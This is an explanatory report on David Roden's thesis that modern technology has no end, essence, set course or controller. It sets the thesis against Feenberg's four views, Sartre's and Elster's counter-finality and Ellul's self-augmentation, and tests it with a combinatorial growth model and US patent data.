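# Counter-finality of technology: whether modern technology has an essence or a set course, and whether anyone controls it

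## What is claimed about technology, and the views it opposes

The philosophy of technology is the study of what technology is, how it changes its users' lives, and how far anyone can decide its development. Several of its disputes are about modern technology as a whole, which includes power grids, farms, software, surgical procedures and office routines, along with the people who keep them going. Some philosophers have thought that this whole serves human needs, others that it follows a path of its own, and others that it has a hidden nature which explains both its successes and its damage. The counter-finality thesis, which contradicts all these views, is that modern technology as a whole serves no end, has no essence and follows no fixed course, and that neither human beings nor technology itself controls it.

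The thesis is mainly the work of David Roden, a philosopher who has lectured at the Open University in Britain. In *Posthuman Life* (2014), he argues that people cannot anticipate how the beings who might one day succeed them through technology would see the world. The seventh chapter is about technology itself, because a society that wanted to permit or prevent such successors would need some control over the process that produces them. Roden (2018) put the conclusion more starkly in *Disconnection at the Limit*, a later article that refers back to this chapter, where he wrote that planetary technology is "not even an autonomous monster ruled by impersonal principles of efficiency". He thus rejects both the idea that people control technology and the idea that technology controls people, which those who give up the first idea often adopt instead.

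### Technique, technical system and finality

A technique is a repeatable way of getting something done. For example, a cook can boil an egg by lowering it into boiling water and lifting it out after six minutes. The pan and the timer are artefacts, while the technique is what the cook does with them and can easily teach to someone else. Many techniques, such as alphabetical filing, need no machine.

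The French sociologist Jacques Ellul, whose work underlies much of Roden's argument, used the word more narrowly. *The Sociology of Technique* explains that, for Ellul, technique is the rational methodology that people develop to reach an organisation's goals as efficiently as the technology and social organisation of the day allow. The wider definition suits this report better because it leaves efficiency out. It therefore does not assume that efficiency is at the core of everything technical, which is one of the points in dispute.

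Cooking the egg depends on much more than a kitchen. Gas or electricity has to reach the stove, a farm has to keep hens, a steelworks has to supply the pan maker, and somebody has to inspect the eggs. The technical system consists of every technique in use, connected in this way, together with all the artefacts and the people and institutions that use them.

Finality, or *telos* in Greek, is an end towards which someone directs an action or a process. The cook's action has finality because the cook wants a soft-boiled egg, and the pan maker and the gas company have ends too. Roden can accept this, because his claim is about the technical system as a whole. In a restaurant kitchen, someone plans the separate jobs so that together they produce a dinner. Roden thinks the jobs in the technical system serve no such common end.

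Feenberg (2003), in *What Is Philosophy of Technology?*, a lecture to undergraduates in Japan, explains that for ancient Greek thinkers a *technê*, the knowledge that guides a craft, included the purpose of the thing made. The purpose of medicine was to heal and the purpose of carpentry was to build from wood, whatever the individual craftsman thought. Modern common sense instead treats a device as a means to whatever ends its users choose. This change made it possible to ask what all the devices together are for, and to doubt that the question has an answer.

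### The four claims

The thesis contains four separate claims.

1. The technical system as a whole serves no end, whether a human end or one of its own.
2. Modern technology has no essence, meaning a nature that makes it what it is and explains how it behaves everywhere.
3. Modern technology has no itinerary, meaning a course of development that it would follow whatever people chose.
4. Nobody controls the technical system, and the system does not control itself. Control here means the ability to bring a process to a chosen state and keep it there against disturbance.

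The term "counter-finality" comes from Jean-Paul Sartre, who used it for cases in which people's actions work against the ends they had in mind. Roden's 2018 description of the overgrowth of technology as "contrary to any end" partly echoes this sense. Read literally, it is stronger than the claim that the technical system has no end. Moss on a north wall neither serves nor frustrates anyone's purpose. To support the claim, Roden needs to show only that the technical system, like the moss, serves no purpose. Showing that it also defeats the ends people pursue through it would require separate evidence.

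The claim about control also comes in a weaker and a stronger form. According to the review of *Posthuman Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Roden's argument starts from the tendency of techniques to multiply other techniques, often in unrelated fields. Advances then come from many small causes and nobody can foresee where they will lead, so the whole is no longer under "complete" human control. Few people would dispute this weaker claim. The stronger claim is that people lack control even in a looser sense, such as the ability to keep development within limits they have agreed on. The failure of foresight does not establish this by itself, because control can also work by correcting changes as they happen, as a thermostat does when it holds a room at twenty degrees without a weather forecast.

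### Feenberg's grid of four views

Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher who has written on the politics of technology since the early 1990s, sorts the main theories into four groups using two questions. The first is whether technology is neutral, with means and ends completely separate, or carries values, so that the means bring some ends with them. The second is whether people are free to decide how technology will develop. He calls technology "humanly controlled" if they are and "autonomous" if they are not.

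| | Autonomous | Humanly controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Determinism | Instrumentalism |
| Value-laden | Substantivism | Critical theory |

Instrumentalism is the view that technology is a neutral tool that its users control. Feenberg considers it the standard modern view, which most people take for granted, and illustrates it with the American slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people". A gun works equally well for a bank robber or a police officer, so on this view only the person holding it is morally responsible for how it is used.

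Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own course and that society adapts to it. Feenberg places it in the neutral row because determinists usually think that technical advances serve needs and faculties all humans share, as the car extends the feet and the computer extends the brain. His historical example is Japan after 1868. The Meiji state imported Western technology, firmly believing that it would serve Japanese values, but the technology soon appeared to be undermining them. Feenberg treats this as evidence for determinism against instrumentalism, though he notes that scholars still dispute how much of its originality Japan has kept. Roden's thesis allows another reading, because the government's failure to get what it wanted from the imports does not show that they were taking Japan along a predetermined path.

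Substantivism is the view that technology carries its own values and develops independently of human choice. Feenberg explains it by contrasting money with religion. Money seems at first to serve almost any way of life, whereas a religion commits its followers to one. Substantivists, including Martin Heidegger, think technology is more like religion because a society that adopts it takes on efficiency and power as its ruling values and loses its older ones.

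The remaining cell, critical theory, is Feenberg's own position, which he has since renamed critical constructivism (*Critical Constructivism*). On this view, technologies carry values, but which values depends on their design, and people could choose among designs more democratically.

Writers use these labels differently. Pietarinen (2020), in *Overcoming Substantivism-Determinism with Pragmatist Philosophy of Technology*, draws a chart with one axis from instrumentalism to substantivism and another from determinism to voluntarism, the view that technology is whatever people individually or collectively choose it to be. He argues that determinism cannot be separated from substantivism, which would make Feenberg's determinist, who considers technology neutral, inconsistent. Vaccari (2020), in *Neosubstantivism as Cosmotechnics*, treats the idea that technology follows its own developmental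 path as part of substantivism, and defines determinism as the idea that technology causes change in every other sphere of life. The rest of this report uses the definitions given with Feenberg's grid.

### Why the thesis fits none of the cells

Roden's denial of human control rules out the right-hand column of the grid, but it does not put the thesis in the left-hand column. Feenberg asks whether the next step in the evolution of the technical system is up to us, and Roden answers that it is not. But Feenberg takes a "no" to mean that invention and development "have their own immanent laws which humans merely follow", which is a second claim that does not follow from the first. A process can be outside everyone's control without anything else controlling it. For example, nobody decides what English will sound like in two hundred years, yet we need not suppose that the language has laws which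 already fix the answer.

Pietarinen's chart has the same problem. A defender of the thesis rejects both voluntarism and determinism, but placing them halfway along the axis between the two would suggest that they accept a mixture of both.

The thesis is harder to place on the question of values. *In and Out of Control*, an essay in which Roden reworks Ellul's theory, concludes that technical processes may be self-augmenting and uncontrollable, but that there are no grounds for thinking they prescribe a particular set of values. This puts him at odds with the substantivists. He does not treat technology as neutral in Feenberg's sense either, because that requires a complete separation of means and ends, and his essay connects particular techniques with the fragile cultural forms they support. A technique can favour one way of life in one place without the whole technical system favouring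 any.

A deeper mismatch is that Feenberg's table has no cell for the view that technology as a whole serves no end. He asks whose ends technology serves and whether people can change them, and each of the four views gives technology some end. For instrumentalists it is whatever users want, for determinists satisfying basic human needs, for substantivists efficiency and power, and for critical theorists the values that a society builds into its designs.

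The two sides need not disagree much about the facts, as one of Feenberg's own examples shows. The designers of the internet had not planned for email. Skilled users introduced it, and by the time of Feenberg's lecture it was the network's most used function. Feenberg takes this as a sign that ordinary people can help to shape technology, and these users did. But the designers did not get the network they had planned, and the users could hardly have chosen everything that later came of email. Such influence is real but falls well short of control as defined above. Feenberg and Roden disagree about whether many such influences, suitably organised, could ever amount to control.

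Vaccari criticizes a present-day "neosubstantivism" that treats technology as the main actor in history. One of his examples is Kevin Kelly, founding editor of *Wired*, who describes the global network of machines as an organism and titled his book *What Technology Wants*. Roden would agree that technology wants nothing, but Vaccari's complaint is that such talk hides the people behind technical change. Its promoters present technological acceleration as spontaneous and free of vested interests, when in his view a few powerful people manage innovation through commercial and proprietary control. If he is right, saying that no one controls technology may excuse those people too easily. His objection has force against anyone who infers that nobody controls any part of the technical system because nobody controls the whole. A company can decide what it sells and who may use it, but it is much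 less clear that one company, or all of them together, can decide what the system becomes. Vaccari himself hedges on how far anyone can "manage" technology today.

### Why each claim needs its own evidence

Some of the four claims could be true while others are false, as the boiled egg example shows. When the cook turns off the stove, the water in the pan cools to room temperature. The cooling has no goal, yet anyone can predict its direction and end point. So showing that technology has no goal would not rule out that it follows a fixed course.

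Whether technology has an essence is also a separate question from whether it has a set course, though philosophers have often joined the two. In *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, Feenberg complains that essentialist theories fail to distinguish between significantly different ways of realising technical principles, so that technology "rigidifies into destiny". This is a fair criticism of theories that infer a fate directly from a nature, but a theory can accept that technology has an essence without making that inference. The rules of chess make it the game it is, but they do not determine how any particular game will go. Nor does a predictable course require an essence. The people in a crowd leaving a stadium have no significant nature in common, but most of them will still head for the exits.

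The claim that technology has no set course is consistent with the claim that nobody controls it. The first implies that people's choices affect how technology develops, and the second that nobody can make it develop as they intend. Together, they imply that the history of technology could have gone otherwise, but that no one could have picked the alternative. Someone could accept that technology has no set course and still think that people can control it.

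Unpredictability also does not settle whether technology has a fixed course. Pietarinen points out that deterministic laws do not guarantee prediction, since ordinary differential equations can completely describe a chaotic system whose future states nobody can forecast. A long record of failed technological forecasts would therefore be compatible with strict determinism. Showing that technology has no fixed course requires evidence that different choices or accidents would have led to a different outcome.

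Roden's method depends on separating such claims. In *In and Out of Control* he divides Ellul's theory into an account of the essence of technique, which rests on efficiency, and an account of the conditions under which technique becomes autonomous. He rejects the essence and keeps a modified version of the conditions. Vaccari's analysis of substantivism suggests a similar separation. He finds two founding theses in it, one about technology's independence from human control and one about the values it embodies, and a person can hold either without the other.

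Readers of Roden have not always distinguished these claims. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews starts from the claims that no one fully controls technology and that it has no inherent goal. It then suggests that people may have to give up adapting technology to their morality and accept the "inevitability" of adjusting themselves to its advance. This is close to determinism as defined above. The absence of a controller does not support it, and the claim that technology has no itinerary counts against it, because if that claim is true, no particular advance was inevitable.

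## Counter-finality: actions that defeat their own ends

Jean-Paul Sartre set out the idea of counter-finality in the *Critique of Dialectical Reason* (1960), in which he tried to reconcile existentialism with Marxism. As an existentialist, he believed that people choose their actions and are responsible for them, but as a Marxist he also believed that history makes people what they are. Harcourt, in *Introduction to Sartre’s Critique of Dialectical Reason (1960)*, describes the book as an attempt to keep both beliefs and thinks Sartre never fully removed the tension between them. Counter-finality was part of Sartre's answer because it explains how people can be trapped by circumstances they never wanted but that their own past actions produced.

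### Worked matter

Sartre calls purposeful human action *praxis*. *Dialectic and History* (Banaji, 2021), an introduction to the *Critique* that translates many of its passages, gives Sartre's definition of praxis as a project that goes beyond existing conditions towards an end and, through work, leaves its mark on matter. If a farmer digs a ditch to drain a field, the drained field is the end and the ditch is the mark. The ditch will outlast the farmer and will keep draining the field even in dry years, when the crop needs the water.

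Sartre calls matter that people have shaped in this way "worked matter", and he calls the part of life in which it constrains them the *practico-inert*. It is practical because it comes from action, and inert because it has no purposes of its own and cannot adapt when people's needs change. Coins, machines and cleared hillsides belong to the practico-inert.

Much of what people make does roughly what they wanted, but counter-finality occurs when the changes that many people make to matter combine to work against the ends for which they acted. Sartre considered this the most basic form of alienation, meaning the experience of one's own activity as a foreign power. McBride (1991) explains in *Sartre and Problems in the Philosophy of Ecology* that Sartre thought no society so far had possessed enough to satisfy everyone's needs. This scarcity has forced people to keep working on their surroundings,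 often on a scale large enough for the results to rebound on them.

### The forests of China

One of Sartre's first examples is the deforestation of China. As McBride recounts, peasants cleared trees from fields and mountainsides for several thousand years as farming spread. Each household acted sensibly, since it needed wood and land. But without tree roots to hold the soil in place, rain washed it off the bare slopes and into the great rivers. Silt clogged the rivers, which flooded repeatedly, especially on the great northern plain. The floods caused famine, so people who had cleared land to grow food had helped destroy harvests.

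Sartre remarks that the whole process looks like a machine built on purpose, as if an enemy who wanted to torment the farmers of the plain had hired troops to strip the mountains of trees. He writes that the enemy was in fact the peasant himself. McBride adds that the peasants never saw it this way, at least until recent times, because each saw only a patch of ground that needed clearing.

The damage passed through soil and water, so households could harm one another without hostility or contact. The same clearing might have done little harm on firmer ground, far from a river that already carried a heavy load of silt. The peasants acted freely, but the combined effect of their actions depended on physical facts they had neither arranged nor understood.

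One difficulty with Sartre's summary is that the family that cleared a mountain plot in one century was not necessarily the one that starved on the plain two centuries later. If they were different families, the first got what it wanted and the second suffered for it. The clearing then did serious harm, but it did not defeat its own end. Sartre can say that the peasant was his own enemy only by treating the peasantry, across regions and generations, as a single agent.

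Sartre also does not present the outcome as fated. He mentions that averting the consequences would have required a programme of reforestation, and McBride argues that such programmes remain possible in both China and the Amazon, given the right social and economic arrangements. Sartre traced the floods back to human action partly to show that people could do something about them.

### Spanish gold and the factory

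Sartre's second long example, which he took from Fernand Braudel's history of the Mediterranean, begins with people who, unlike the Chinese peasants, had a common plan. The government of Philip II of Spain, who reigned from 1556 to 1598, wanted to accumulate precious metal from the Americas, and it organised the mining, shipping, melting and minting for that purpose.

Banaji traces how, on Sartre's account, the policy of enriching Spain became the source of its decline. Many individuals outside the government's enterprise used the coins for their own purposes, and their separate dealings carried the gold out of the country. Meanwhile, the growing quantity of metal lowered the value of each coin, so prices rose. Employers cut wages, and workers were too scattered to organise in their own defence. Later the population fell, labour became scarce and wages began to climb again.

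This case casts more doubt on human planning than the first, because it shows that a powerful organisation with a single aim can also suffer counter-finality. The history is less certain, though, because economic historians dispute how much of the century's inflation came from American metal (mostly silver) rather than other causes, such as earlier population growth. The case is therefore more useful for illustrating the mechanism than for explaining what happened to Spain.

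Sartre then applied the same analysis to the factory. A machine embodies other people's past decisions about how the work should be done, so the worker who operates it has to make certain movements at a certain pace and cannot change them. According to an essay in *Historical Materialism* that explains Sartre's idea of alienation, what the worker makes becomes capital and belongs to the capitalist.

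Sartre lists air pollution and occupational disease among the counter-finalities of industry. He mentions low wages and technological unemployment separately, and connects them with the fact that "the machine was created to replace man". An owner who buys a machine to employ fewer people, and then does, has achieved the intended end. So even in Sartre's own discussion of technology, some of the harm comes from owners achieving ends that the workers did not share.

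### Elster's stricter version

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster adopted Sartre's term in *Logic and Society* (1978) and defined it more narrowly, using the fallacy of composition, the mistake of thinking that what is possible for any member of a group must be possible for all of them together. For instance, any villager can sell a cow at this week's price, but if every villager brings a cow to market on the same morning, the price will collapse. In Elster's version of counter-finality, each person acts on a belief that can be true of any one of them but not of all of them together, and because they all act on it, they produce a result that none of them intended.

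In a simple model of this, 100 farmers each own a wooded plot. A farmer who clears the plot gains 10 from the extra crops, but each clearing also causes erosion that reduces every farmer's return by 0.2, including that of the farmer who cleared. If *n* farmers clear their plots, each of them ends with 10 − 0.2*n*, and each of the others ends with −0.2*n*.

| Farmers who clear | Result for each who clears | Result for each who does not |
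|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 9.8 | −0.2 |
| 50 | 0 | −10 |
| 100 | −10 | – |

A farmer who looks at the uncleared valley can truthfully think, "If I clear my plot, I will be 9.8 better off than I am now." This is true of any one of the hundred farmers if the others leave their trees standing, but it cannot be true of all of them together. If they all clear their plots, each gains 10 but loses 20 to erosion, and ends up 10 worse off. The model also removes the difficulty in Sartre's example, because the people who clear the land are the same people who suffer from the erosion.

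If an agronomist explained all this to the farmers before they cleared any land, they would no longer hold the false belief, but each would still have just as much to gain by clearing. If the other 99 clear, a farmer who holds back ends at −19.8, while one who joins in ends at −10. Clearing is better by 9.8 whatever the others do. Elster treats this as a separate problem, which he calls suboptimality, in which people foresee the outcome but no one can do better by acting differently alone. Game theorists call it a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

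Information can help when people are mistaken about what others will do, as the Chinese peasants may have been. But if the problem is incentives, the farmers need an enforceable agreement. A fine of 10 for each clearing would turn the private gain of 9.8 into a loss of 0.2, so the farmers would leave the trees standing.

Spanish gold fits Elster's definition fairly well. One person with twice as many coins can buy twice as much, but if everyone has twice as many coins and there are no more goods to buy, prices will tend to double and nobody will be richer. The belief that more coins would make everyone richer was less foolish for a single country, because Spaniards could buy foreign goods until prices abroad caught up. The factory example fits badly, since an injured worker need not have acted on any belief about what everyone could do.

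### Side effects and invisible hands

Counter-finality is one kind of unanticipated consequence. In a 1936 article, the American sociologist Robert Merton traced the unanticipated consequences of purposive action to causes such as ignorance, error and an interest in immediate results so strong that people ignore everything else. His category includes good consequences as well as bad ones. It also includes side effects that leave the original end intact, as when a man builds a pond for his ducks and gets frogs as well.

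One of Sartre's later examples, thalidomide, is a borderline case of counter-finality. He considered it in notes from the mid-1960s, which McBride discusses. Doctors had prescribed the drug to pregnant women as a sleeping pill in the late 1950s, and it caused severe deformities in their children. It worked as a sleeping pill, so the deformities were a side effect with respect to that end, but they defeated what the women wanted for their children. On Elster's definition, however, the case is not counter-finality, because each woman's risk did not depend on how many others took the drug.

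Good results can arise in much the same way as the floods did. In *Unintended Consequences*, Elster (2012) places Adam Smith's "invisible hand" in a line of related ideas that runs from Adam Ferguson's remark that history is the result of "human action, not of human design" through Hegel to Marx on alienation. Like Sartre's peasants, Smith's merchants attend to their own affairs and together produce something none of them had in mind, but what the merchants produce benefits the public.

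Whether a result counts as counter-finality can depend on whose ends are considered. If two ferry companies on the same route keep cutting fares to win each other's passengers, they may end up with the same shares of the traffic and much less money. The companies have then defeated their own ends, but their passengers benefit from the lower fares.

### From reversed ends to no end

Everyone in Sartre's examples pursues an end. The peasants want food, and the Spanish government wants treasure. The thesis about technology is that the technical system as a whole has no end. Someone might argue from cases like Sartre's to this thesis by claiming that technology so often produces the opposite of what people intend that the whole system cannot be serving an end.

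The ferries show why this does not follow. A government may have licensed two companies so that they would undercut each other. Both companies' plans then fail, but the arrangement does what the government intended. Hegel applies the same idea to world history in his "cunning of Reason". He holds that individuals who pursue their private passions, often to their own ruin, unknowingly serve a larger purpose. There may be good reasons to reject this view, but even many ruined plans are not evidence against it, because we would expect them if it were true.

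Actions can also add up to a whole that has no purpose of its own, without defeating anyone's purpose. Roden's *Promethean and Posthuman Freedom*, an essay on musical improvisation, compares people living in fast-changing technical systems to an improvising musician, who makes irreversible moves with materials they can neither fully know nor fully control. When a jazz group improvises, each player may have a reason for each phrase, though nobody has decided beforehand what the whole performance will be.

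Sartre's cases still weaken one common reason for believing that technology has a purpose, though they don't show that the belief is false. Technology's parts fit together so well, and so much of it seems to move in the same direction, that something can appear to be aiming at the result. The Chinese floods gave the same impression. Sartre himself warned against this mistake in interpreting history. In a passage that Harcourt quotes, he complains of Marxists who turn a result "into an objective deliberately aimed at" without evidence.

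Reversals might also be indirect evidence about whether anyone controls technology. If someone were guiding the technical system towards human welfare, we would expect them to notice the damage it did and change course. Erosion that continued for thousands of years suggests that nobody was doing this for China's rivers. But it is little evidence about whether someone was guiding the system towards another end, such as the power of a few. In many other cases, people did notice the damage and respond, as when governments took thalidomide off the market.

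To show that the technical system serves no end, one would first have to say what serving an end involves. The obvious possibilities are that someone directs the whole system towards a result, or that the system tends to return to a certain state when disturbed, as a body returns to its normal temperature. One would then have to show that neither is true of the technical system, and that its apparent directions have other explanations, such as competitive selection. The example of the farmers cannot settle any of this, because the model is built on the assumption that nobody is in charge of the valley.

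### Sartre's word and Roden's

Sartre agreed with part of the thesis. Gorz's 1966 essay *Sartre and Marx* defends him against the idea that a purpose in nature governs human history. Sartre called history "a totalisation without a totaliser", a phrase quoted in Penguin Random House's description of his *Critique of Dialectical Reason*. The phrase means a process that combines people's actions into a whole, although nobody does the combining.

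But he also thought that counter-finality depends on human purposes, because without them actions would have no ends to defeat. Banaji quotes him as saying that without praxis "everything disappears, even alienation". People caused the floods and the inflation, so they could in principle understand them and, by acting together, regain some control over the results, a possibility that Roden's thesis does not guarantee.

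Roden may have taken the word from Sartre, but his published use of it does not establish this. He calls the "planetary engine", his phrase for technology on a global scale, "non-purposive, counter-final, not a project". He gives no source for "counter-final", and the article, which mainly discusses Jacques Derrida and François Laruelle, never mentions Sartre. The word "project" may point to Sartre, because it is one of his central terms and someone thinking of the *Critique* might well use it alongside "counter-final". But it is also an ordinary English word, and other philosophers Roden has studied, such as Heidegger, gave it a special sense of their own.

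Roden puts "counter-final" between two expressions that simply deny a purpose, so he seems to use it for the absence of an end more than for the reversal of one. The reviewer of Roden in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews instead writes that science loses "a certain finality" when it loses human input. This suggests that science once had an end and might recover it, which would not be possible if it had never been a project.

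## Self-augmentation: techniques that produce further techniques

If nobody directs the technical system, its growth needs another explanation. Roden's is self-augmentation, the tendency of techniques to multiply the development of other techniques. He took the idea from Jacques Ellul's *The Technological Society*, written between 1952 and 1954 (Crabtree 2022). Roden keeps much of Ellul's account of how technique grows but drops his view that technique had become a power in its own right.

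### Ellul's five features

Ellul gave the technical system five defining features, which Vaccari lists as automatism, self-augmentation, monism, universalism and autonomy. A dairy farm can illustrate all five.

Automatism concerns the choice between methods. Suppose a machine milks forty cows in the time a person needs to milk five. Ellul thought that once people have measured such a difference, they have no choice left, because the more efficient method prevails and a farmer who keeps to the old one goes out of business. Self-augmentation is the way adopting one technique then leads to others. With the machine, the farm collects more milk than its old churns can hold, so it buys a refrigerated tank. The tank makes it worthwhile to send a tanker lorry, and because the lorry mixes milk from many farms, the dairy needs a faster test for bacteria.

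By monism, Ellul meant that techniques depend on one another so closely that they form a single whole. He concluded that people cannot hope to suppress the "bad" side of technique and keep the "good" one. Universalism means that the same methods spread to every country and every kind of activity, so that the farmer's accounts and the children's schooling come to be organized like the milking. Autonomy means that no outside standard governs technique. The farmer's religion and the minister's politics may delay the machine, but Ellul did not think they could determine its future.

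He held that technique now progresses almost without decisive human intervention. People still do the inventing, but he thought it hardly matters which people. Thousands of technicians, most of them anonymous, make small improvements until the next advance needs little more than someone to combine them. Techniques also create problems, like the bacteria in the mixed milk, that only further techniques can solve. Since nearly everyone approves of technical progress, there is never a shortage of people to work on it.

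Ellul summed up this growth in two laws. The first is that technical progress within a civilisation is irreversible. The second is that it tends to grow geometrically, multiplying by the same factor each time (2, 4, 8, 16), rather than arithmetically, adding the same amount each time (2, 4, 6, 8).

Ellul did not think the owners of the machines were in charge either. Vaccari points out that Ellul expected the automatism of technique to crush capitalism, and he quoted with approval the passage in *The Communist Manifesto* that compares bourgeois society to a sorcerer who has lost control of the powers he called up.

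Someone could accept Ellul's account of how technology grows and reject the rest of his argument, since people may still be able to control something that grows without their help. In his later book *The Technological System*, Ellul himself discussed self-augmentation and automatism as characteristics of technological progress, and autonomy separately, as a characteristic of the technological phenomenon.

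### What Roden keeps and what he drops

Roden keeps the idea of self-augmentation. In *Posthuman Life*, he writes that its "multiplicative effect" extends to techniques in "adjoining or separate domains". The effect on separate domains matters for his argument. Craftsmen who learned to grind better lenses for spectacles made telescopes and microscopes possible, and the microscope later changed medicine. A spectacle maker who could have foreseen better spectacles could hardly have foreseen the germ theory of disease.

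Roden, in *In and Out of Control*, rejects efficiency as the essence of technique because it would make Ellul's theory inconsistent. Techniques can multiply as Ellul describes only if people can repeat them in different settings, and Roden argues that defining technique by efficiency is incompatible with this. Machine milking, for example, is the same technique on any farm, but it is efficient on a farm with forty cows and a reliable electricity supply and a waste of money on a farm with two cows and no electricity.

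Roden replaces efficiency with iterability, an idea he borrows from the French philosopher Jacques Derrida. Derrida argued that a piece of writing must be able to work without its author and in contexts the author never imagined. A stranger can follow a recipe, for example, long after the cook who wrote it has died. Roden adds that repetition always depends on some particular mechanism, such as an apprenticeship or a printed manual, so techniques keep a history even though they can be repeated elsewhere.

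This revision makes the theory easier to believe, but it also removes one of Ellul's explanations for the lack of control, which is that the most efficient method always prevails, whatever people prefer. Roden therefore has to rely more on how techniques might multiply and spread, and how fast.

### A model of growth by combination

The economist Brian Arthur argues that technologies evolve by combination. "New technologies are never created from nothing," he and Wolfgang Polak wrote in 2006, in a passage that Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014) quote in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, a preprint on American patents. Inventors build them from existing components, and each new technology can then become a component of others. The preprint gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. It requires precise control of repeated heating and cooling, which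 laboratories do by computer, and the isolation of short DNA fragments, which draws on chemical engineering.

In a simple model of self-augmentation, every new technique combines two old ones. Suppose there are *M* techniques, which form *M*(*M* − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair has a 1% chance of yielding a new technique in each time step. With 20 techniques there are 190 pairs, so on average 1.9 new techniques appear in the next step. With 40 techniques there are 780 pairs, which yield an average of 7.8. Doubling the number of techniques therefore roughly quadruples the number of new ones per step.

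This is faster than the geometric growth of Ellul's second law, in which every doubling takes the same time. If new techniques appear continuously, and we simplify the number of pairs to *M*²/2, then *M* grows at a rate of 0.005*M*². Starting from 20, *M* = 200/(10 − *t*), where *t* is the time in steps. The first doubling, from 20 to 40, takes 5 steps, the second takes 2.5, and the third takes 1.25. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into the first 10 steps, and *M* becomes infinite at step 10.

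| Step | If new techniques appear once per step | If they appear continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 35 | 40 |
| 8 | 61 | 100 |
| 9 | 79 | 200 |
| 10 | 110 | no finite value |
| 15 | about 87,000 | – |

The middle column shows what happens if exactly the average number of new techniques appears at each step. The number of techniques stays finite because those that appear during one step cannot combine until the next, but it soon grows absurdly fast.

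Solé, Amor and Valverde (2016) treat the general case in *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks*. They call the point at which the number of inventions becomes infinite a singularity. They show that one will eventually occur if the rate of invention rises as the number of inventions raised to any power greater than one, so the full effect of pairing is not required. With a power of 1.5 instead of 2 and the other numbers unchanged, the singularity would come at about step 89.

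### What the model leaves out

Nothing real grows like this for long, so the model must leave something out. One thing it leaves out is that most combinations are useless, such as the exploding prosthetics and espresso-making toothbrushes that Youn and colleagues mention. The model gives these pairs the same chance of producing a technique as any other. It also lets a pair that has already produced one go on producing new ones forever. In reality, once people have put wheels on a suitcase, they cannot expect many more techniques from combining the two.

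Somebody also has to try the combinations. Suppose a society has enough inventors to test 1,000 pairs in each step. With 45 techniques there are 990 pairs, so they can test them all. With 10,000 techniques there are about 50 million pairs, but the inventors can still test only 1,000 and will still find about 10 new techniques per step. Once there are more pairs than the inventors can test, the number of techniques rises by the same amount each step. This is an arithmetic progression, which Ellul thought no longer described the growth of technique.

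Techniques also become obsolete, as the telegraph key has. Solé and colleagues tested what happens when older inventions become less likely to contribute to new ones, and found that the result depends on how quickly their contribution declines. In one version, it declines slowly and never reaches zero. A number γ measures the speed of the decline, and a singularity occurs only if each combination contains more than 1/(1 − γ) inventions. For pairs, γ has to be below one half. At exactly one half, an invention followed by a hundred others contributes a tenth as much as an invention followed by only one, and growth is only exponential.

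In the other version, old inventions fade so quickly that people effectively forget them. Growth accelerates at first but later settles to a constant rate, so there is no singularity. For example, if inventors can use only the 40 newest techniques, they always have 780 usable pairs, which yield 7.8 new techniques per step however many older techniques exist. Solé and colleagues call the growing store of unusable inventions a "black hole".

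They did not try to reproduce the actual history of patents, so we cannot tell from their results which version is closest to the truth. But the results show that growth by combination need not be explosive. This bears on the prediction, associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, that technological progress will accelerate towards a singularity this century. Vaccari treats that prediction as a descendant of Ellul's idea of self-augmentation. Kurzweil bases it on the claim that evolutionary processes grow exponentially, but combination alone does not guarantee even exponential growth.

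### Evidence from American patents

Many writers have argued from examples that inventions are combinations. *Scientific Creativity*, an article on the psychology of discovery, reports an analysis of 100 breakthrough discoveries and 100 historic inventions in which every one turned out to be a combination. This result is a little suspicious because, with enough ingenuity, one can describe almost anything as a combination, so it is hard to see what would have counted as a counterexample.

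Patents provide a stricter test, because officials classify them for reasons unrelated to this question. *Invention as a combinatorial process* (Youn, Strumsky and colleagues, 2015) uses US Patent Office records from 1790 to 2010. Examiners give each patent one or more codes for the technologies responsible for its novelty. One code, for example, covers the use of superconductors above a certain temperature for measuring and testing. The roughly 161,000 codes fall into 474 broad classes, and when the office introduces a new code, it reclassifies older patents to match.

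Of all the patents, 77 per cent had at least two codes. The share with only one fell from nearly half in the nineteenth century to about 12 per cent by the end of the period. The share of new patents that introduced a combination of codes no earlier patent had used stayed close to 60 per cent for almost two hundred years. The rest reused a known combination, presumably in most cases to improve on an earlier invention.

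The number of new codes grew along with the number of patents until about 1870, but then its growth slowed sharply while patents and combinations continued to multiply. Youn and colleagues conclude that invention now comes almost entirely from combining existing technologies. Combinations are unlikely to run out, since 161,000 codes make about 13 billion pairs, even without counting larger combinations.

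The preprint also examined whether inventors combine technologies from different fields, which is relevant to Roden's phrase "adjoining or separate domains". It classed a combination as narrow if all its codes came from one class and as broad otherwise. About half of the combinations were narrow before 1930 and about 30 per cent in the decades after the Second World War, but the share has more recently returned to about half. Even the patent for recombinant DNA, the technique behind genetic engineering, has 20 of its 24 codes in a single class. Roden is right that techniques contribute to separate fields as well as adjoining ones, but the patent data do not show invention becoming steadily broader.

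These figures support the claim that inventions are mostly combinations. But self-augmentation implies that having more techniques makes new ones appear faster, and a constant share of new combinations among patents does not show this. The number of patents might have grown because there were more engineers, or because the law made patents more valuable.

The slowdown in new codes is a problem especially for the pair model. If codes are the components, their number hardly grew after the late nineteenth century, so the model predicts that patents should have settled to a constant rate. Instead, they continued to grow roughly exponentially. This may be partly because inventions came to combine more components, as the rising average number of codes suggests, and partly because many patented inventions became components of later ones without ever receiving their own code. We would expect the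 second explanation from Arthur's theory, but a count of codes cannot confirm it. Patents also leave out the many techniques that nobody patents, such as alphabetical filing.

### Is invention becoming harder?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, examines the human effort behind technical progress. It defines research productivity as the rate of growth that research achieves, divided by the number of researchers. If 100 researchers once raised crop yields by 2 per cent a year and it now takes 400 to do the same, research productivity has fallen to a quarter of what it was. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity had fallen substantially in the American economy as a whole and in particular fields such as computer chips, farming and medicine. Growth continued because the number of researchers kept rising.

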